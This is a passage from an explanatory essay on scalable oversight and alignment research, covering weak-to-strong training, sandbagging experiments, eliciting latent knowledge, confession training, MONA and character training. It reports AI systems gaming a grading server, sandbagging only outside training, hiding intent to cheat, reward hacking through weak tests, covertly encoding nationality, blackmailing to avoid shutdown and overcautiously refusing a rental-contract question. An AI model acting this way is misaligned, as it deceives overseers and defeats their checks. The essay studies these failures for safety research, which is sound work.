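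The reward-modelling result is the worst of the three, and it matters most to the developer of a reward function. For that developer, the weak supervisors are people rating work beyond their understanding. If they were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the reward model to 62%. Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately the reward models ranked existing answers. They left for future work whether such a model would remain reliable when a policy is trained against it, which is when the reward models of Gao and colleagues failed.

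On the same task, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall within the first pass through the training data, as it started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the PGR in reward modelling and 15 points on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires knowing the right answers.

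*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions by proof. In its bounds, the student is limited mainly by the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, and training should stop before the student fits the supervisor's labels too closely. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.10, the student's error would be at most 0.20. A developer could work this out from the disagreement without any correct answers to check the student against. But a student that had learned something false would also disagree with its supervisor, so the developer would first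 have to know that the assumptions hold.

Burns and colleagues did find one trend in favour of the method. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, even though they were trained to copy their supervisors. This trend may not hold for future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, errors included. The students in the study had learned to predict human writing, not the errors of small models. They may also have read human answers to many of the test questions during pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge will not be available in the same way. A small experiment with images partly addresses the worry about pretraining. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a model pretrained without labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet.

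### Nine AI researchers and an answer key

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

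Each agent could submit predictions any number of times to a server that held the right answers, and receive a PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account, that the test questions therefore worked as tuning data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Performance on other tasks is a cleaner test of the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding.

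Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78. The method compares each weak label with the untrained student's own preference, estimates how far to trust the label, corrects it, trains the student, and repeats. On production data the student's preferences were too faint to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they questioned the student badly by asking only for a one-word choice between A and B. One trial of one method can't rule out the approach at scale, but nobody has yet shown that it works there.

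The agents also gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it without consulting the supervisor. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or inferred which model had written a solution and how often that model was right. Some recovered individual answers from the server by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheats they detected and patched the environment, but the agents found new cheats. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

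The task had an answer key, and human experts could follow what the agents had done. Anthropic chose it for that reason and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. It hopes that a training method that succeeds on many checkable tasks could then help with fuzzy ones, such as scoping a research project. Like a driving examiner, Anthropic would be relying on results it can check to predict results it cannot, this time for training methods. The fall from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code shows that a method can lose about half its value even when applied to another checkable task.

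### When a model holds back

The experiments so far assume that the student is doing its best. A policy with aims of its own might deliberately do mediocre work on tasks where nobody could tell, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment on sandbagging by Ryd and colleagues from the University of Oxford, Redwood Research, Anthropic and the MATS research programme.

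One team prepared a model that gave plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, although it was capable of much better. The tasks were Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. A second team tried to restore the model's performance by training it, with only a weaker model as supervisor (GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B) and ten answers known to be right. The first team knew the second team's methods and could prepare against them.

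| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, scored by a weak supervisor | Almost nothing on Olympiad mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama |
| The same with Llama, when the model could tell training from deployment | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

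Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When a weak supervisor gave the scores, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor found convincing, so its reward rose without any gain in accuracy. When the scores came from the ten verified answers, the model hardly ever produced a right answer, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer is less than 1%. If imitation first raises the model's success rate to 30%, that chance rises to about 94%. The Decoder gives roughly this explanation for the success of the combination, saying that imitation breaks the habit of answering wrongly and reinforcement learning then strengthens the right answers.

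The most surprising result in the table is that ten verified answers were enough to bring out most of an ability the model already had. For a developer with a hard-to-verify task, it could be worth paying experts for months to get ten answers right, but even ten may be out of reach for the safety assessment.

The bottom row is more worrying because a model that recognises training can answer correctly during training and go back to sandbagging once it is in use. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning then partly brought it back, because the model learned to behave well only in training. The remedy is to make training and deployment look the same to the model. This is getting harder, since models are becoming better at recognising tests, as Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 found, according to The Decoder. Sandbagging that researchers deliberately put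 into a model may also be shallower than sandbagging that develops by itself, and long projects offer many more chances for quiet sabotage than single questions do.

### The vault and the camera

Ryd and colleagues could measure their success because they had the right answers. A developer without such answers would like to ask the model directly what it knows about its own work. Paul Christiano described an early form of this difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards an agent may not know something the agent knows, even if the overseer is more intelligent. For example, an overseer who wants original art may not recognize a copy of a picture it has never seen, whereas the agent knows that it copied.

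The wiki entry *Informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, which is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer could then use all the information the agent had, but only if it understood something about how the agent's mind is organised. For example, an agent that defends a computer network may recognise an attack in traffic that the overseer can also see but cannot interpret.

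*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states this problem more exactly. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge from the predicted video whether the outcome is good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they like. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might also swap it for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

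To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the picture is there. The developer therefore adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer trains the reporter on simple cases, where people can follow everything that happened and supply the right answers, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

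Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers accordingly. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone, and gives that as its answer.

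| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture of the room | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can contain only cases like the first two, because the people writing the labels would get the third wrong. On those cases the reporters give identical answers and earn identical scores, so training does not favour the honest one. Labelling mistakes favour the dishonest one. If people label 10,000 cases and make 20 mistakes, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect direct translator only 9,980. More careful labelling can at best make their scores equal.

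Simplicity might also break the tie in favour of honesty, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that may be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, the translation could be extremely complicated, while the human simulator needs only a model of people. The developer could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the system would still be searching for plans that fool every camera at once.

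### Two repairs and their counterexamples

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where the three had written their report, offered prizes for solutions. The centre's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample the centre had listed so far, and the centre then looked for a new counterexample.

Several entrants wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI system, which might, for instance, have to guess the predictor's internal activity from the reporter's answers. The answer "The diamond is gone and there is a picture in front of the camera" should help the second system more than an answer anyone could have got from the video.

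A dishonest reporter, however, can pass on information in code, for example by using "Yes, it is" and "It is, yes" to mean different things. Even if the developer allows only the words yes and no, the reporter can use its answers to questions that people can't answer as a code. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million different states. Requiring all the answers to be consistent with each other makes a code much harder to construct. Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter could still choose between consistent stories about things the camera doesn't settle, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The centre grants that this counterexample needs an additional pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make one.

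Another proposal is that the developer could penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly, as a human simulator's can. For example, a thief might raise a picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. A person watching the video notices the first nine attempts, but the tenth falls between two frames. The direct translator gives almost identical answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because hardly anything in the vault has changed. The human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

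This requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal activity, but the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the activity but greatly changes the facts described. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply too, and it might receive a heavier penalty than the human simulator.

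These counterexamples are weaker evidence against a proposal than a failed experiment would be. The centre wants a method that works in the worst case it can think of, so it rejects a proposal if it can imagine a single predictor that defeats it, however unlikely real training is to produce that predictor. A developer might reasonably accept a repair that works on most networks, but it would be hard to tell whether the repair had worked on a particular network, because the two reporters differ only where nobody can check the answer.

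### Asking for honesty, and reading it off

A more direct method is to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, an account of whether it had complied with its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could change the reward for the answer. A policy that cheated could keep the reward from cheating and earn more by admitting it. This removes much of the incentive to hide cheating that a penalty would create.

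In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or overlooked more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest.

The method relies on telling the truth being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. That is plausible for gross misconduct such as deleting a test, because the record contains the evidence and a false account takes effort to construct. It is less plausible for a weak argument in a safety assessment, because if the judge can't see the weakness, "I found no problems" may score as well as an admission. The vault's human simulator would give that answer. The method also can't reveal mistakes that the policy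 hasn't detected.

Researchers can also bypass what a model writes and examine its internal activity. One of the methods that Anthropic's agents developed does this, and it reached a PGR of 0.93 on the chat task. It shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and searches the student's activity for a signal that gives consistent verdicts, so that

P(A is better than B) = 1 − P(B is better than A).

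This search needs no labels. The signal could equally mean "better" or "worse", so the method chooses the meaning that agrees with the weak supervisor on most pairs. It then trains the student mainly on the pairs where the signal and the supervisor agree, and keeps adjusting it to be confident and consistent.

Consistency is a weak test of truth, however, because a prediction of what a typical person would prefer also reverses when the answers swap places. The search could find that prediction instead. This hardly matters for chat answers, where much of what the task measures is what people prefer, but it would matter a great deal for the vault.

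Read-outs work best when the researcher knows what to look for. In one experiment, a model was trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "dance", without revealing it. The model still represented the word internally, and interpretability tools, which translate parts of a network's activity into words or recognisable concepts, could pick it out. The researchers knew there was one word to find and could confirm that they had found it. Scheming, by contrast, may not correspond to any single word or signal, and nobody has a collection of models known to scheme naturally on which to test a detector.

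If a read-out proved reliable, a developer might be tempted to add it to the reward. Training would then favour any internal activity that registers as honest. A policy could produce such activity by being honest, or by representing the facts it is hiding in a form that the tool does not detect, much as o3-mini learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. Keeping the read-out out of training avoids this pressure, but the read-out can then only warn the developer about a finished policy, and the developer still needs something else to reward.

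## Reward the method or shape the motives instead of scoring results

When nobody can judge a policy's results, a developer can still try to influence how the policy works or what it is trying to achieve. Similarly, a patient who cannot judge an operation can ask whether the surgeon follows accepted procedures and cares about patients. But the developer has to create good methods or motives by training, which only works if somebody or something can recognise them. It is unclear whether either approach removes the need for a competent judge or only changes what the judge has to recognise.

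### Two ways to trust a solar cell

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith defines verification as reaching justified confidence that something is as it should be, and he distinguishes output-focused from process-focused verification. An engineer who measures how much electricity a new solar cell produces is checking the output. A customer is relying on the process if they trust the cell because the maker's earlier cells worked, because they understand the principles behind the design, or because the maker would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied. An auditor's report counts as output-focused if the auditor's reliability does not depend on the maker's, which rules out an auditor that the maker funds and staffs.

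Checks that work regardless of who made the product are rare. Carlsmith's best candidate is factoring, where a quick multiplication would expose wrong factors even if a superintelligence supplied them. Tests of a solar cell are less secure, because a superintelligence might design a cell that passes them all and still doesn't work. An engineer who trusts the tests also assumes that an ordinary company built the cell. Carlsmith thinks a good part of the alignment problem comes from losing this kind of background assumption.

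He is fairly optimistic about many of the results people want. He thinks that, with AI help, people could probably recognise a cancer cure that worked and was not catastrophically harmful. But the safety assessment is a forecast, and nobody can check a forecast directly before the event, so trusting any forecast partly means trusting the process that produced it.

Carlsmith suggests several reasons for trusting a process. A model may have done well on similar tasks that people could check, or learned by imitating people. Its written reasoning may reveal its motives, or researchers may have ruled out the main ways its work could be bad. Most of these reasons fail if the model is deliberately misleading its overseers. A judge who can recognise good output can reward it, but Carlsmith notes that a good reason to trust a process does not necessarily provide a way to train a model to follow a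 trustworthy process.

### Scoring each step

Process supervision rewards a policy's method by scoring each step of its work, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing step-level supervision, which Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied further.

Step scores give the training algorithm more information than outcome scores. If a policy makes a mistake in step 12 of a 20-step mathematics problem, an outcome score gives the whole attempt 0, while step scores reward the first 11 steps and penalise the twelfth. Step scores also penalise the errors in an attempt that reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel out. Mathematics suits the method because valid steps lead to a valid conclusion, and a person can often check a line of algebra without being able to solve the problem.

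In other fields, a series of reasonable steps can lead to a bad result. Suppose a policy writing the safety assessment runs a test for scheming, gets a worrying result, and proposes a different test because the first has a known weakness. The judge approves, since every test has known weaknesses. If a scheming model has a 30% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, a policy that can try ten tests has a 97% chance of finding one the model passes. A judge who read the whole record might notice the pattern, but would then be back to judging the whole assessment.

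Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar failure in an experiment. A Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The second model's scores did not reveal the problem because each test was correct.

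The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve. The experiment therefore shows that step scores can fail in this way, but not how often they would in ordinary training.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An AI that writes easy tests for a program is rewarded only because the program then passes them. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because getting the high reward takes at least two steps. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

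In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

An overseer sets the approval by estimating how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Training optimises only one step ahead, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

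Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9, and that the resulting program earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on easy ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests, because their total is 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, which are equal, so it favours neither. If the overseer adds even 0.05 for good coverage, MONA favours thorough tests. But if there were no such bonus and easy tests earned 0.95 for being correct more often, MONA would favour them too, because the mistake would be in the score for a single step.

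In the experiment, the MONA policy earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but wrote programs that did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same scores, and MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it. Patching a reward function requires someone to find the hack first.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that the approval must not depend on what happens next. A policy rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to pass on nationality through its tone. It wrote approvingly of a Welsh teacher's finances, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had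 very little money to spare. The MONA policy did not do this. But when the researchers based the approval on the decision that a frozen model made from the rewritten text, the hidden signals returned.

MONA also gives a policy no incentive to learn a plan whose merit the overseer cannot see. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought the program's Move 37 was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have given it a low score. A MONA policy can still do better than its overseer, because recognising a good plan is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because the damage such systems can do is still limited.

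A developer with millions of steps to approve would probably train a model to approve them. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a simple grid world from the original MONA paper. The policy should push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the task. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In data released with the original paper, ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, the policy never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

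Heath attributes this mainly to insufficient training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because a policy that has learned very little may not have learned to cheat either.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as special-casing the tests or flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers should make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but they are unsure how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system. Short-sighted training also does not guarantee a short-sighted policy. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours recalled an argument by Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month would not learn to take over the world, because that would take longer. Irving called the argument completely wrong. He said that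 a model could write a multi-year plan within a week, and that each part of the plan might also take less than a week.

With MONA, the overseer therefore doesn't need to recognise cheating spread over several steps, but does have to recognise a good step before seeing where it leads. The bank's engineers can probably do this for a plan to replace the old program one part at a time. For the safety assessment, the overseer would have to judge which experiment is most likely to reveal scheming, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experts make such judgements reliably.

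### Training a character

Character training aims to produce a model that does good work because of its own values, even when nobody is checking. The developer writes down how the model should behave and why, then uses that description to create training documents, example conversations and scores. If the training succeeds, the model acts on its values in situations that no score covers.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. The document states that it plays a crucial role in training. Carlsmith, who drew the distinction between outputs and processes, is one of its two lead authors, and several Claude models contributed.

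OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how models should behave. The Spec opens with the company's aims, which include preventing serious harm, but OpenAI does not intend these as direct instructions to the model. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

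Irving told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic mostly uses virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, along with a few hard rules. He said OpenAI relies on many more rules, puts less effort into giving the model a unified personality, and wants it to defer more to people.

A judge can usually decide more easily whether a model disobeyed an instruction than whether it acted as a wise and honest person would. But suppose the bank's policy discovers a way to make a security problem disappear from the tests without fixing it, and no rule or instruction mentions the trick. A model that cared about the bank's customers would have a reason to report the problem. A deferential model might ask someone what to do, which would be just as good if that person understood the problem. Mistaken values could do more damage in the model that acts on its care for customers, while the deferential model depends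 more on the people giving the instructions.

### Whether trained values carry over

The best public evidence that trained values carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was safety training that consisted mostly of chat conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to use tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

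| Extra training | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last row is the most important because its conversations were quite unlike the tests. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the larger set of examples, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

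Training on situations close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have missed this difference.

These results are encouraging and count against the view that models learn to behave well only in the exact situations they have practised. However, almost anyone can recognise blackmail, so the tests show only that good values can carry over to an unfamiliar situation where the right action is fairly clear. Conscientious people can still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, and the tests do not show that a model with good values would notice a mistaken assumption in a safety assessment or choose the more informative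 of two experiments.

The training also needed a judge that could recognise a good response, although the questions were ones that people understand fairly well. The researchers got worse results when they selected examples with Anthropic's existing preference model than with a language model that simply checked whether the AI had refused to misbehave. They think the preference model judged behaviour poorly in these situations. The most important step in producing the advice conversations was having Claude compare each response with the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

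Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning. But they used training tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence about training with scores that reward bad work. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating. The earlier experiments with faulty coding tests showed that rewarded cheating can spread into broader misbehaviour, so developers who use character training still need to be careful about the other rewards.

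Irving distrusts this kind of generalisation partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. He told 80,000 Hours that the model had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but would write racist poems after the team also trained it to write poetry. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would not make such a basic mistake. Irving replied that a recent Claude model had refused to help with his rental contract because it treated his question as something like a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation may improve as models do, but thinks AI companies rely on it too heavily.

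Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, sketched this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere above human level, where none of the training data would apply. He adds that a perfectly good superintelligence could probably supervise its own training if someone could send it back in time. But the weaker model comes first and has to recognise good behaviour in its stronger successor.

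*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists four things a developer would need in order to rely on a model's motives. First, the model must follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully rebel, and the developer must be able to check this accurately. Second, the model must not be faking its good behaviour. Third, the developer must understand generalisation well enough to be justifiably confident that the model will also follow instructions where it could rebel. Fourth, those instructions must rule out rebellion. Carlsmith regards the first three as deep challenges and does not call the list a solution.

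The first requirement again needs a judge, but only in safe situations that people understand. The rest depends on the model keeping the right values in situations that people cannot check, and being able to tell what those values require.

### Does the score have to be right?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward is a tool for shaping how a policy thinks. On this view, a reward function can be useful even if maximising it would be a disaster, as long as it produces good habits of thought. Turner therefore objects to the common practice of treating a reward function as a description of what the developer wants, then looking for ways a powerful system could maximise it with terrible results.

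The mathematics of training supports the first part of this. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change to the policy after it gives answer y to task x is

change in θ = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here θ stands for the policy's internal numbers, η sets the size of the update, and A is the answer's advantage, as in GRPO. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the answer more likely. The score affects the update only through A, which multiplies that direction. Nothing in the formula gives the policy a desire for high scores, and the scores may never appear in its input.

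Turner gives the example of a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer might first give the dog a treat for lifting its front paws, as a step towards standing, even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. Turner also argues that people are a better guide to AI training than evolution is, because a person's values develop through learning and the brain's own reward system. People do not generally end up valuing only the activity of that system.

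Turner adds that a policy that acquires good values early might preserve them. If it comes to care about producing bananas, it has a reason to steer its later training so that it keeps producing them. He calls this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. It applies equally to a policy that cares about fruit in general and only appears to care about bananas, so the early values have to be the right ones.

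The formula also supports the main reply to Turner. If a judge regularly approves answers with invented sources, each update makes such answers more likely, whether the policy gave them to get a high score, to please people, or out of habit. Reward therefore builds the judge's systematic errors into the policy's habits. An imperfect score can be good enough if its errors are mostly random, or if the policy rarely produces the answers that the score overrates.

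The loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues provides evidence for both sides. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed a penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still did not mention nationality openly. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to do so before this training, and therefore rarely tried it. This fits Turner's view, because the model did not learn the behaviour that would have scored highest. But it still conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries and used it in its decisions, which was the systematic error that the data rewarded.

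Other evidence is also split. In Anthropic's inoculation experiments, permission to cheat prevented much of the wider misbehaviour even though the scores still rewarded cheating, which supports Turner. Kutasov and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour with documents and stories, without scoring it. On the other side, Gao and colleagues found that quality fell as training continued against a flawed reward model, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton's solver learned to fool its judge. Scoring errors affected behaviour in both cases, and neither result depends on showing that the policy valued reward. Hacker Opus misbehaved when it could see a grader, which suggests that some policies may also learn to care about how they are scored.

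Turner's argument is therefore strongest against the demand for a reward function that a superintelligence could safely maximise. Nobody has to write such a function if no policy has to maximise it. But a developer who uses scores as a tool still needs to know which habits the scores are producing. The dog trainer can stop rewarding lifted paws once the dog stands up, because anyone can see it standing. A developer training a policy to write safety assessments would have to tell whether it had learned to look for the truth or to write what reviewers find convincing.

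## Test whether the reward still holds for a stronger model

A developer who has found a reward function that works will want to use it again. Suppose the bank's engineers score code with a mixture of tests, an AI critic and spot checks by people, and the resulting program has run for a year without trouble. They now want to train a more capable policy. They could keep the same reward function, but all their evidence for it comes from a weaker policy, and the new one may find ways of fooling the critic that the old one missed. According to step 5 of the argument, a reward function that works at one capability level is not assured to work at the next. The engineers would therefore like to test theirs before they rely on it.

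### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) calls a design robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the system fully maximises whatever it is optimising, then asking whether the result would be acceptable. A reward for passing tests fails this check if the system could also earn it by editing the test file, even if the current policy has never tried to do so.

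A design can also fail because the system is weaker than the designers assumed. Garrabrant's example is a system that does what it predicts people would approve of. With perfect predictions, it does only what people would approve of, but if the predictions are poor and the design combines many predicted people, the errors can multiply until the system pursues something that looks random.

For a reward function, the most relevant case is when one part of a system is stronger than another. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, strengthening only the suggester may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Garrabrant uses the term "robust to relative scale" for a design that avoids this. A commenter, Adam Shimi, doubted that this property is as fundamental as the others, since the two parts often get the same training and should be about equally strong.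 His objection is fair for two copies of a model in a debate, but it doesn't apply to human raters or a frozen reward model.

Garrabrant's definitions make steps 4 and 5 more precise but don't provide evidence for them. He accepts that people may have to use designs that are not very robust and be careful not to push them too far. His check for scaling up is also strict, because a policy that never comes close to maximising its score may never reach the plans that fail the check.

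### What Yudkowsky's list adds

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives dozens of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Several are relevant to the five steps.

Yudkowsky argues that human raters make predictable errors. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and a policy that maximises the predicted rating will seek out cases that people get wrong. This argument supports steps 2 and 4, and experiments on flattery and overoptimisation have confirmed a mild form of it. He also claims that a sufficiently powerful system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters, since it could secure the highest score by taking control of the reward. No experiment tests that claim, and it assumes a policy that pursues reward. Turner says training does not generally produce such a policy.

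On step 3, Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell whether a powerful system's plan will have good consequences by inspecting it, because the plan will rely on facts they don't know. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century who are shown the design of an air conditioner and could study every part without understanding why cold air came out. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since those people could have switched the machine on and felt the air. It applies better to plans that people can't safely try before approving them, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

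His argument about test conditions supports step 5. A developer cannot let a dangerous system attempt catastrophes and then penalise it for those it causes. The developer has to train the model at a level of capability where failure is survivable, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to a level where failure is not survivable. Some problems may not appear at the safe level. For instance, a model has no real opportunity to overthrow its operators until it is capable enough that an attempt would probably succeed.

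Yudkowsky thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that people today are not on course to find the methods in time without being able to retry after a fatal mistake.

On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky expanded on that last point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He compares the problem to that of space probes, which engineers cannot visit to repair. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. Engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth could have exactly reproduced those conditions.

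His other space example is closer to the problem of a faulty judge. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. A developer could be in a similar position if a new policy learned to fool the judge and the developer used the same judge to look for problems.

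Yudkowsky grants that people can learn from weaker systems, but says they have to learn enough. Several commenters replied that they had never disputed this, and that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. One described a probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each capability level, which people can reduce by preparing with less capable systems. How much depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how similar successive models are. The post makes a good case that a mistake about step 5 could be very harmful, but it does not settle how likely the mistake is.

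### Rehearsing with people who know the answer

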